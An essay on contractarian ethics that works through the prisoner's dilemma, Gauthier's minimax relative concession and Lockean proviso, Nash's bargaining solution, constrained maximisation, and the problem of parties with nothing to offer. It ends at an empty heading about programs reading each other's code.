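# Morality as a bargain: would competing agents converge on moral norms, and what happens to those with nothing to offer?

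## How self-interested bargaining could produce morality

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms are the rules that rational, self-interested agents would agree to because each gains from the agreement. Its modern form goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who could each threaten the others' lives would have reason to accept rules of peace. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) recast the idea as a bargain over the gains from cooperation, using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Contractarians hold that even agents without sympathy or a conscience would have reason to act morally.

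Suppose several capable agents with different aims, such as merchants, tribes or states, come into contact. None cares how the others fare, and each can gain by cooperating or by cheating. A contractarian expects them to settle on rules such as keeping one's word and leaving other people's property alone. It is an open question whether they would, and whether those rules would count as morality if some of those affected had nothing to trade.

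### Why two maximisers do badly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the obstacle to cooperation with a small example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it away, without seeing the other's choice. Two caps are worth 5 points to each of them, the preferred cap alone 3, the less preferred cap alone 1, and no cap 0. In the table, Bill's points come first.

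| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill does not know what Rose will do, but keeping is better for him either way. If she gives, he gets 5 points by keeping and 3 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. The same is true for Rose. So two agents who each maximise their own score end with 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had given.

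This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a version about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The exact numbers matter little, because any game has this structure if a player does best by cheating a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both cheat, and worst when cheated. The players don't have to be selfish. If Bill and Rose were collecting caps for two different charities, they would face the same choice and, by the same reasoning, would raise less for both charities than if they had cooperated.

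Larger groups can face a similar problem. Some benefits reach everyone once enough people contribute. A common pasture, for example, survives if enough farmers keep their cows off it. Each farmer does best when the others hold back and she does not. Unless her restraint would decide whether the pasture survives, she is better off grazing her cow, and if all the farmers reason this way, the pasture is ruined.

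Three terms from bargaining theory describe Bill and Rose's situation. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Both keeping is an equilibrium because whoever switched to giving would drop from 1 point to 0, and it is the only equilibrium here. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without an agreement, here 1 point each. The *cooperative surplus* is what the parties gain by cooperating, beyond the disagreement point. Here, each would gain 2 points by going from 1 to 3. Contractarians see morality as a means of obtaining that surplus.

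A promise to swap does not guarantee the swap, because Bill still does better by keeping his cap, whatever Rose does. Hobbes raised this worry through a character he called the Foole, who holds that it can be reasonable to break an agreement once the other side has done its part. The philosopher Jean Hampton later used a version of the problem against Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, she argued that whatever makes people fight or cheat before the social contract, whether passion or calculation, will still do so afterward.

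Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that moral norms give promises the binding force they lack on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes her example of two soldiers manning mortars against an advancing enemy. Each is better off running whatever the other does, but if both run, the enemy captures both. They need something to hold them at their mortars as a chain would, and a commitment to keep promises and punish those who break them can do this. This explains why norms are useful, but not why a self-interested soldier would take on the commitment. Contractarians have looked for the answer both in dispositions that other agents can detect and in repeated dealings, where others stop dealing with a known cheat.

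### Many possible bargains

Even if the parties can hold each other to a deal, they still have to choose one, and self-interest alone often doesn't determine which. The same encyclopedia entry imagines Claudia and Laura claiming shares of a bottle of wine. If their claims add up to no more than the whole bottle, each gets what she claimed. Otherwise they fight, and both end up worse off than with no wine at all. An even split is an equilibrium, but so is everything for Claudia and nothing for Laura, because if Laura is sure that Claudia will claim the whole bottle, any claim of her own would start a fight.

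The terms of a bargain also depend on what happens to each party if they fail to agree. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analysed a dispute between two men, Luke and Matthew, over a limited resource. Open conflict was the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew could press harder. Three of the most influential formulas for dividing the gains give Matthew the larger share. He has a *threat advantage*, meaning that he gets better terms because he can hurt Luke or do without him, though nothing in the story suggests that he deserves more.

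### Norms that a procedure makes correct

Whether terms reached through such bargaining could be moral norms depends on what makes a norm correct. Constructivists in ethics hold that a norm is correct because a suitable procedure produces it. Elections work this way, since properly casting and counting the votes determines the winner, and there was no winner to discover beforehand. A trial is different because the accused either committed the crime or didn't, so a jury can follow every rule and still reach the wrong verdict.

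The philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws the same distinction within ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). What she calls substantive realism holds that moral truths exist independently and good procedures track them. Her own view, procedural realism, holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. The political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1980 that "there are no moral facts" apart from the procedure for constructing principles of justice (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*).

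This makes the choice of procedure very important. Sharon Street, a constructivist in the tradition of David Hume, starts from whatever an agent already values and asks what follows from it. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued other people's suffering above all else, would have reason to torture. Korsgaard replies that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in others as well as in himself. A contractarian need not settle that dispute. The contractarian procedure is a bargain, and it restrains Caligula only if other people can make him worse off for being cruel.

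### Contractarianism and contractualism

Philosophers use "social contract" for two different procedures. *Contractarianism* asks what self-interested rational agents would agree to for mutual advantage, and Hobbes and Gauthier are contractarians. *Contractualism* assumes agents who already want to be able to justify themselves to others, and holds that moral norms are those they can justify to each person. It descends from Immanuel Kant, and its proponents include Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles no one could reasonably reject.

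In *Contractarianism*, Moehler says that contractarians aim to derive moral conclusions from assumptions that are not moral in the traditional sense: facts about human nature, the conditions of cooperation, and agents who look for effective means to their ends. If this works, "why be moral?" becomes the easier question "why be rational?". Another argument for the approach is that rules that suit even the unscrupulous should survive the presence of a few unscrupulous people, while rules that rely on goodwill may not.

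Critics answer that the assumption of selfishness distorts the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) points out that people who can trust one another may not need the burdensome safeguards that purely selfish bargainers would insist on. Nicholas Southwood also objects to self-interest as the motive for morality. A contractarian who has wronged someone has reason to be annoyed at his own irrationality, but it is hard to see why he should feel guilty towards the victim. I see no simple answer to this objection in contractarianism's starting assumptions, though Gauthier thought people who lived by such norms would come to care about them.

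Rawls rejected the bargaining model because of threat advantage. "To each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness, he wrote in 1958. He proposed instead that people choose the basic principles of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, strength or idea of a good life. As a result, he wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), "no one is able to design principles to favor his particular condition." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know who they are. Men with property can then use their stronger position to keep political rights for themselves, and everyone else may rationally accept the terms. Behind the veil, nobody knows whether he is one of those men. All the parties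 reason from the same information, so any one of them can choose for all, and they have no need to bargain.

In both traditions, rules of justice are needed only under certain conditions. Rawls, following Hume, called these the *circumstances of justice*: goods are moderately scarce, people care more about their own aims than about other people's, and cooperation can benefit each of them. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined a world so abundant that everyone had whatever they wanted without effort. Rules about property would have no use there. Hobbesian contractarians add a condition about power. Moehler, for example, assumes that agents are by nature equal enough to threaten one another.

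### Convergence and justification

Contractarians often make two claims together. The *convergence claim* is the prediction that competing sophisticated agents will come to follow shared cooperative norms. The *justification claim* is that the norms such agents reach are genuine moral norms. Evidence about how agents behave bears directly on the convergence claim, but establishing the justification claim also requires an argument about what makes a norm moral.

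Agents could converge on norms that are not moral. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who model the evolution of cooperation, showed that when enough members of a group will punish offenders, almost any norm can become stable, including a harmful one. Honour killing can persist in places without strong public institutions partly because a reputation for revenge deters insults. Members of a group can also cooperate to exploit outsiders. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had an actual, often unspoken agreement to maintain white supremacy. Contractarians can reply that such an agreement is irrational because the people it excludes could have contributed and everyone could have gained from including them, but this reply doesn't apply to people who have nothing to contribute.

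The justification claim could also be true without convergence. Perhaps the correct norms are those that ideally informed bargainers would choose, even if real agents stay stuck like Bill and Rose or settle into different conventions in different places. Most modern contract theories concern a hypothetical agreement like this. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made. Defenders answer that the imagined agreement helps show what reasons people have, and doesn't create an obligation as signing a contract would. On that reading, the theory could be true even if people had often broken their actual bargains.

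Messina and Wiens observe that contractarian theories struggle to find principles that are both uniquely rational and morally compelling. Moehler agrees that rational choice theory alone cannot pick out a moral principle, and he narrows the options by describing the bargainers' situation. His agents want lasting peace above all and do not know how strong they will be in future conflicts. He argues that they would first guarantee each party the means of subsistence, if the disputed goods are sufficient, and divide the rest according to bargaining power. The guarantee appeals to them because any of them might one day be the weaker side. An agent that knew it would always be the stronger side would not have that reason to accept the guarantee, but Moehler excludes such agents by assuming that the parties are roughly equal.

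### Parties with nothing to offer

The cap trade shows what happens when that assumption fails. In this version, Rose has no cap and no way of damaging Bill's. Bill has 1 point if he keeps his cap and 0 if he gives it to her. No deal can leave him with more than he already has, so they have no surplus to divide, and Rose has nothing to threaten him with. She may need the cap badly, but her need does not affect his decision unless he cares about her.

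Real parties can be in Rose's position. Each member of a contractarian agreement must benefit from including the others, so each must be able to contribute something or at least threaten disruption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement risks leaving severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside the scope of justice. Contractualism does not automatically include all of them either. Rawls based equality on the capacities for rational choice and for a sense of justice, which animals and some human beings lack.

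*The powerless* are beings who can neither benefit nor harm the stronger parties enough to affect the terms of a bargain. They are the hard test for contractarianism because, among parties who need or fear one another, self-interest and ordinary morality support many of the same actions, so a bargain can seem to explain both. Most people believe that the powerless have *moral standing*, meaning that others owe them duties for their own sake. But the powerless give others no reason to bargain with them, so a theory that derives duties from bargaining must either find another basis for these duties or deny that they exist.

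## Gauthier's bargain over the gains of cooperation

When parties have something to offer one another, a contractarian still has to say which bargain they would strike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* is the most complete and influential contemporary one. His bargainers know their own talents and property and take no interest in how the others fare.

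Gauthier set out the core of the argument before the book, in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979). He describes several factories that each save money by discharging waste into the air, though together they lose more from the smoke than they save. They could agree to stop, but some of them hardly suffer from the smoke or would find clean disposal expensive, so a deal that benefits everyone may have to include payments from the factories that gain most. Many different sets of payments would leave every factory better off, and Gauthier wanted a rule that singles out one of them. He explained separately, with a theory about agents' dispositions, why a factory would then keep its word.

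### Relative concessions

Gauthier measures how well people do by their own preferences, and such scores have no common unit. He therefore can't compare Ada's gain with Ben's directly. He compares what each party gives up with the most that party could have given up:

relative concession = (best possible payoff − actual payoff) ÷ (best possible payoff − disagreement payoff)

A party's best possible payoff is the most it could get while leaving the others no worse off than they would be without a deal. Relative concession ranges from 0, when a party gets its best possible payoff, to 1, when it gains nothing by agreeing. Multiplying all of Ada's scores by ten would multiply both the top and bottom of her fraction by ten, so her relative concession would stay the same. Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, is to choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small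 as possible.

Suppose Ada and Ben each get 0 if they fail to agree. They could cooperate in three ways, which would give Ada 0 and Ben 50, Ada 60 and Ben 40, or Ada 100 and Ben 0. They can also mix these arrangements, for instance by tossing a coin between two of them. So on a graph with Ada's score first, the best outcomes open to them lie on the straight lines from (0, 50) to (60, 40) and from there to (100, 0).

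Ada's best possible payoff is 100 and Ben's is 50. At (60, 40), Ada's relative concession is 40/100, or 0.4, and Ben's is 10/50, or 0.2. Moving from there towards (100, 0) shrinks Ada's concession and increases Ben's until they are equal at about (66.7, 33.3), where each concedes a third. Beyond that point, Ben's concession is the larger one and keeps growing. Gauthier's rule therefore gives (66.7, 33.3), where the larger concession is as small as possible.

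His 1979 argument for the rule goes roughly as follows. Ada and Ben cannot reach agreement unless at least one concedes a third or more. If it were irrational for Ada to concede that much, it would be irrational for Ben too, because a policy that is rational for one person is rational for everyone. They would then never agree, although both would gain by agreeing. So it must be rational to concede a third, and since nobody needs to concede more, conceding more would be irrational.

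Gauthier's argument depends heavily on the premise that everyone must adopt the same policy. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, objects to his picture of fully rational bargainers who all pursue mutual advantage. She argues that this in effect gives them equal bargaining power, so he has built impartiality into his definition of rationality and cannot claim to have derived it.

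Gauthier also held that the rational bargain is fair. Ada's *relative gain* is the fraction of her possible gain that she gets, which is 1 minus her relative concession. Minimizing the largest relative concession therefore also maximizes the smallest relative gain. At (66.7, 33.3), Ada and Ben each get two thirds of what they could have gained. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, takes this to capture impartiality in sharing the benefits of cooperation, and concludes that "rational bargaining and justice coincide". If he is right, an argument about what self-interested agents would accept also supports the justification claim.

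### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash had already solved the two-party problem differently in 1950. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four axioms he started from. Changing the units or zero point of a party's scores should not affect the outcome. Parties in identical positions should get the same (*symmetry*). The outcome should be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Finally, removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome.

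The only solution that meets all four conditions is the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. For Ada and Ben, that outcome is (60, 40), with a product of 2,400, compared with about 2,222 at Gauthier's (66.7, 33.3).

Gauthier's rule breaks the last of the four conditions. Suppose that every outcome giving Ada more than 60 became impossible. Nash's solution would still be (60, 40). Under Gauthier's rule, Ada's best possible payoff would drop from 100 to 60, so getting 60 would no longer be a concession. The result would move to about (50, 41.7), and Ada would lose 16.7 points. This is not obviously a mistake, since people do bargain by comparing what they get with what they might have had. The economists Kalai and Smorodinsky had proposed essentially the same two-party solution in 1975.

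### Threat advantage

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so both change when it moves. Suppose Ada could seize goods worth 40 to her if the talks failed. The loss would also hurt Ben, but keeping his payoff at 0 shows the effect of her gain alone. The disagreement point is now (40, 0), and the outcomes they can achieve together are unchanged. Ben's best possible payoff falls from 50 to 43.3, because Ada would refuse any deal that left her with less than 40.

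| Disagreement point | Gauthier's rule | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (66.7, 33.3) | (60, 40) |
| (40, 0) | (74.8, 25.2) | (70, 30) |

Ada gains about 8 points under Gauthier's rule and 10 under Nash's, all at Ben's expense. She doesn't have to seize anything, as long as they both know that she could. This threat advantage grows with her power. If she could seize 70, both rules would give her 85 and Ben 15.

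Gauthier objected to these figures because he wanted a theory of justice, though someone who only wants to predict how Ada and Ben will behave may accept them. Lehning quotes him in *Right Constraints?*: "Fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position."

In the 1979 paper he had treated the starting point as neither just nor unjust, and he used an imaginary planet to show the problem with this. The Purple People live well on one island. On another, the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can cross the sea, and they could wipe out the Greens without risking serious retaliation. A faction that Gauthier calls the Hobbists points out that, without an agreement, the Purples do best by killing the Greens and taking what they have, so there is nothing to bargain about. Gauthier thought that doing this would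 be wrong even if the Purples had no feelings for the Greens. But he admitted that minimax concession could not explain why, and that he needed a constraint on the starting point.

### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier adapted the constraint from John Locke, who held that people could take unowned things as their property if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick interpreted this as a ban on acquiring things in ways that make others worse off. Gauthier turned it into a general limit on how people may treat one another before they bargain. His *Lockean proviso* "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". In *Providing for Rights*, Hubin and Lambeth (1988) regard this as his clearest wording of the proviso.

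Gauthier measures better and worse against how each party would do if the other were absent. If Ada takes Ben's goods, she is better off than she would be without him and makes him worse off than he would be without her. She may not count those goods as hers when they bargain, so the disagreement point goes back to (0, 0). If she had grown the 40 herself on land that Ben had no use for, she could count them, and Gauthier would regard (74.8, 25.2) as just. The proviso removes advantages that come from plunder but leaves those that come from talent or luck.

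Gauthier thought it also gave people rights over their own bodies. Ada would have her own strength whether or not Ben existed, so she does not take advantage of him by using it. She does take advantage of him if she uses his strength against his will, because she benefits and keeps him from using it himself.

James Buchanan started the bargain from where the parties would end up if each simply pursued its own interest. John Harsanyi started it from the *threat point*, where each does whatever strengthens its bargaining position against the other. Gauthier rejects both in chapter 7 of *Morals by Agreement*, arguing that the result can be impartial only if the bargain starts from a point where no party has taken advantage of another.

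The proviso permits some troubling harms. It allows people to worsen another's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own. Hubin and Lambeth note that it sets no limit of proportion, so someone could ruin a neighbour to escape a trivial loss. It also permits pollution that merely happens to hurt others. In Gauthier's own example, a man fishes upstream and kills the fish below him with his waste. Since he would have dumped the waste anyway, he gains nothing from having a neighbour downstream and has not taken advantage of that neighbour.

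Comparing people's situation with what it would be in someone's absence also has a result that Gauthier cannot have wanted. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner in a region where the only other owner is even crueller and would have all the slaves if the first man were absent. The first man's slaves are better off than they would be without him, so by this measure he has not worsened their situation, and the proviso permits what he does.

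Hubin and Lambeth argue that Gauthier's proviso is too strict in other cases. Suppose two farmers share a valley, and each cares about outdoing the other. The better farmer enjoys his success more because he has a rival to beat, and his rival would rather farm alone than be shown up. The better farmer therefore gains from an interaction that worsens the other's situation, and he may owe compensation simply for farming well. Gauthier excludes such cases by assuming that the parties don't care how the others fare. Hubin and Lambeth reply that self-interested people have good reason to care, since having more wealth or strength than a rival improves their later prospects. They still think that a bargain should start from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they object to how the proviso defines that situation.

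### Whether self-interested agents would accept the proviso

According to Lehning, Gauthier's bargainers have rights before they start to bargain. If so, part of morality is in place before the contract, and a contractarian must show that self-interest supports that part too.

Gauthier's main argument is that people don't willingly keep bargains that start from robbery. Someone who seizes the products of my labour and then offers a deal may leave me no choice, he writes, "but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009). Ada would have to watch Ben for as long as the deal lasted. Gauthier adds that cooperation on such terms tends to be unstable and depends on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology.

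Ben can announce that he will keep only agreements reached from (0, 0). If Ada believes him, she does better to accept 66.7 than to refuse and get 40. But Ada can announce that she will keep only agreements reached from (40, 0), and if Ben believes her, he does better to accept 25.2 than to get nothing. Each announcement works if the other side gives way, but if neither does, they are stuck at (40, 0). Gauthier needs a reason why rational agents would commit themselves to the proviso rather than to whichever starting point suits them, and the assumption that people pursue their own interests doesn't supply one.

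Carrying out a threat, unlike seizing something, leaves the threatener worse off too. Ada might threaten to burn down Ben's barn, at some expense and with no benefit to herself. Gauthier gives two reasons for keeping threats out of the bargain. One is that a rational Ada would not burn the barn once the talks had failed, because by then she would only lose by doing so. This fits badly with the rest of his theory, in which rational agents can bind themselves to keep agreements even when they would gain by cheating. If Ada can bind herself to keep a promise, she can presumably also bind herself to carry out a threat.

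His other reason is more convincing. Carrying out threats leaves both sides worse off, so agents who can make commitments would do well to give up threats together. But this is most persuasive when nobody knows who would be better at threatening. If Ada knows she is stronger, she may expect to gain more by keeping her threats than she risks by facing Ben's. Neither reason applies to the 40 points in the example. Ada benefits from seizing them, so she would do it, and she would lose something by promising not to.

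Gauthier concedes that the proviso has limits. If Ada could seize 70, a deal reached from (0, 0) would give her only 66.7, so she would be better off without it. He advises Ben to then accept terms that violate the proviso, since 15 points are better than none. Gauthier calls this *acquiescence*, as opposed to compliance, and acknowledges that people with superior technology will often be able to obtain it. So on his own account, Ada has a self-interested reason to respect the proviso only while a deal on its terms gives her more than she could take. The proviso does not bind her at all towards people she has no wish to cooperate with.

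### Several rules for the same bargain

Even if everyone accepts (0, 0) as the starting point, Ada and Ben still have to choose between (66.7, 33.3) and (60, 40). If neither is the more rational choice, we can't use the theory to work out what justice requires of them.

Much of this dispute has been about symmetry, the condition that parties in identical positions should get the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that doesn't follow from rationality. The example of Claudia and Laura's bottle of wine supports him, because their positions are identical but giving Claudia everything is still an equilibrium. Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 by deriving symmetry without moral assumptions. Her argument matters a good deal to contractarians, who would otherwise have to take impartiality from outside their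 theory. But Ada and Ben can't use it to choose between Gauthier's rule and Nash's solution, because both are symmetric.

Nalebuff (2019) points out that Nash's conditions lead to different results if the parties think in terms of sacrifices from an ideal outcome instead of gains over no agreement. That seems arbitrary, so he looks for solutions that are the same either way. If each party's scores run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best possible payoff, these solutions all lie between the outcome with the highest total and the one with the highest equal gains. For Ada and Ben, the highest total is at (60, 40), which is also Nash's answer, and the highest equal gains are at (66.7, 33.3), which is also Gauthier's. Nalebuff can reach either end of the range by adding a different axiom for each, so the choice between them remains open.

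The answer may depend on circumstances. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies which norms are easiest to sustain in economies where people can impose outcomes that break the prevailing norm, but only at a cost to themselves. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the easiest norm to sustain is Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money. This somewhat supports the convergence claim, since it gives agents a reason to settle on some norm for dividing gains. It is less helpful to the justification claim, because if two societies divide their gains differently only because breaking a norm has different costs in each, it is hard to see why either division should be the just one.

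In 1993 Gauthier endorsed Nash's solution in place of his own. Uzan-Milofsky writes that by then Gauthier had abandoned several key points of the book.

### An agreement that nobody made

Gauthier's bargain is hypothetical. He wrote in 1979 that the question to ask about an arrangement is "Would we agree?" rather than "Did we agree?". Dworkin's objection that people aren't bound by agreements they never made is especially awkward for Gauthier, because he promised reasons that a purely self-interested person would recognise.

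Ada can in fact seize 40. She would have agreed to 66.7 if she couldn't, but she may well ask why it should matter what she would have accepted in a weaker position. She would have accepted almost any terms in some situation, so Gauthier has to explain why she should be bound by what she would accept in the situation he describes rather than in any other.

In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier treats the imagined contract as a way of finding out what rationality requires, which assumes that there is such a requirement to find. In 2013 he gave the further answer that, although a real bargain among all the members of a society is impossible, living by the terms they would have reached brings the society as close as it can get to a voluntary association. Many people would find this attractive, but only because they already value voluntary association, and Gauthier's premises don't guarantee that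 Ada does.

A more modest defence appeals to convenience. Agents who can recognise one another as willing to accept roughly fair terms avoid much haggling and fighting, so each has a selfish reason to act as if they had all agreed. This seems right, but it supports having some shared terms without favouring Gauthier's over others that are about as fair.

### The 2013 revision

In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier gave up a more basic assumption, that a rational agent always maximises its own utility. Hurley explains in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected later essays, that Gauthier found it implausible that fully rational people could interact and still miss benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off. The orthodox theory has this consequence for Bill and Rose, who each keep the cap they like less. On the new view, it is rational for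 Bill to give his cap away if Rose does the same. Rational agents are *Pareto-optimisers*, who look for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. They are as self-interested as before. Gauthier argues that two agents both do better if they let mutual benefit guide them than if each looks for the best reply to the other.

He no longer described the problem as one of bargaining either, and he restated his rule in terms of gains. A party's *cooperative minimum* is its payoff when it gets none of the benefits of cooperation, and its *cooperative maximum* is its payoff when it gets all of them. Its proportionate gain is then

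(actual payoff − cooperative minimum) ÷ (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum)

The rule, *maximin proportionate gain*, is to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Ada's minimum is 0 and her maximum is 100, while Ben's are 0 and 50. At (66.7, 33.3) each has a proportionate gain of two thirds, while at (60, 40) Ada's would be 0.6, so the rule gives the same division as before. The two rules must agree because a party's proportionate gain is 1 minus its relative concession.

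The justification has changed. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with Gauthier that the orthodox theory of rational choice cannot support this principle. But Pareto-optimising probably does not support it by itself either. Every point on the two lines in the example is Pareto-optimal, including (100, 0), where Ben gets nothing. To reach two thirds each, Gauthier also needs a standard of fairness.

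His later essays seem to accept this. According to Hurley, Gauthier allowed that another principle might serve, provided its results were relatively efficient and relatively fair, but still held that nobody may better himself by making another worse off. He also used the principle to criticise existing societies, writing that in most of them an elite group of men takes the largest share of the benefits.

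The revision makes the theory less useful as a prediction. In 1986 Gauthier hoped to show that maximisers, whatever they wanted, could reason their way to shared norms. The later argument is about agents who already regard a wasteful outcome as a failure of reason, and competitors need not share that view. If Ada is still a maximiser and can still seize 40, she has no more reason than before to bargain from (0, 0).

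## Agents that can read one another's intentions

Ada or Ben may later gain by breaking their agreement, whatever its terms. Hobbes's Fool, who thinks there is no such thing as justice, would tell them to break it whenever they would gain by it. *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism* (Davis 2017) describes two neighbouring farmers, George and Selma, whose crops ripen at different times. Each would bring in more with the other's help, so they agree to harvest together. George helps Selma first. Her crops are already in the barn when his ripen, so the Fool would advise her not to help him.

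Hobbes's first answer was a state strong enough to threaten promise-breakers with "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect" from cheating. His second was that people who band together for protection would admit someone who held the Fool's view only by mistake, and that nobody can rely on such mistakes. Neither answer works against someone who can cheat unseen. Davis tests Hobbes and Gauthier against a story from Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom.

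Gauthier's answer builds on Hobbes's remark about mistakes. He works out how well people must be able to judge one another's characters before it is in their interest to be trustworthy.

### Constrained maximisation

A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever serves her own aims best, given what the others are doing. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when cheating would serve her own aims better. She need not be any kinder than the straightforward maximiser, and she won't cooperate with anyone she expects to cheat. Her advantage is that other constrained maximisers will cooperate with her.

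How much this helps depends on how well people can read one another's dispositions. If everyone could see everyone else's, constrained maximisers would deal with one another and refuse to deal with the rest. If nobody could, a cheat would get the same offers as everyone else and keep the extra profit from cheating. Gauthier thought real people are *translucent*, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

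Suppose that a cheat gets 1 by exploiting a cooperator, who gets 0. Two agents who cooperate get 2/3 each, and two who don't get 1/3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma like Bill and Rose's. Agents meet at random, and three quantities matter:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
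- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her.

Everyone can count on 1/3, the payoff without cooperation. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a cheat fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he fools someone, with probability rq. Their average payoffs are therefore

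constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Collecting the terms in q gives rp > (r + 1)q, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 1.5/0.5, so p must be more than 3 times q. Constrained maximisers who fall for a fifth of the cheats they meet must then recognise one another more than 60% of the time. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the threshold is 1.1/0.1, or 11. Constrained maximisers who always recognised one another would then do better than cheats only if they fell for fewer than one cheat in eleven. The threshold never drops below 2, because a cheat among honest people has many potential victims.

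As r approaches 0, the threshold grows without limit. A lone constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with, so her disposition can only hurt her. Gauthier's argument is therefore better at explaining how constraint could last once it is common than how it could start. p and q can also change, because constrained maximisers have reason to get better at detecting cheats, as Gauthier observed, and cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding.

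### Whether to act on the disposition

Suppose Selma is a constrained maximiser, and George helped her because he could see that she was one. Her crops are now harvested, she is about to move away, and nobody will hear what she did. Her disposition has already brought her every benefit it can, so why should she act on it?

Derek Parfit and other critics held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates the difference between benefiting from an intention and benefiting from acting on it. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account before tomorrow afternoon. You would clearly gain by having the intention, but by then drinking the toxin can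 only make you ill.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. This principle seems too broad, since it would also require people to carry out disastrous threats. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he proposed that an agent should go through with a plan as long as doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Selma's plan passes this test, because exchanging help is better for her than harvesting alone. Ada's threat to burn Ben's barn fails once he has defied it, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. The test distinguishes promises from threats, which the principle in his book did not.

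It doesn't fully answer the critics. Selma can no longer choose between exchanging help and harvesting alone. She can only choose whether to help George now, and she is better off not helping.

This dispute matters less to the convergence claim than it seems to. If Selma has become someone who will help, and George can see that, they will cooperate whether or not philosophers call her last step rational. If she could drop the disposition as soon as her crops were in, George would have nothing reliable to read. But Gauthier also wanted to show the Fool that he was making a mistake, and that requires the act of helping itself to be rational.

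### The wrong kind of reason

Southwood's objection about guilt applies to constrained maximisers too. Suppose Ada beats Ben up for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, her mistake was to be the sort of person others will not cooperate with if they can tell what she is like. Ben's pain matters only because it explains why he would not deal with people like her, whereas most of us think it is the main reason not to beat him up.

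The objection also applies to how the theory determines whom it protects. In Gauthier's argument, protection depends on bargaining power, not on the capacity to suffer. If a company had enough to trade, Ada would have the same kind of reason to respect its demands as Ben's, although the company feels nothing.

Gauthier took up this problem at the end of his book. He conceded that someone who cares only about his own gains, whom he calls economic man, will regard morality as a necessary evil and be glad of any chance to escape it. His *liberal individual*, by contrast, forms her attachments freely, and when she sees that a practice is fair, she can come to value both taking part in it for its own sake and the people who join her in it. The bargain shows that her moral feelings are reasonable, but she doesn't think about it every time she keeps a promise.

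This is a plausible account of how people come to care about their colleagues and neighbours. Such feelings may also make cooperation easier. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt are hard to fake, so people who have them are easier to recognise as trustworthy. In Gauthier's terms, these emotions raise p relative to q. But the liberal individual's attachments grow out of fair cooperation, and Gauthier gives no reason to expect them to extend to someone who cannot cooperate. His premises also don't guarantee that a rational agent will develop these attachments at all.

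### Programs that read each other's code

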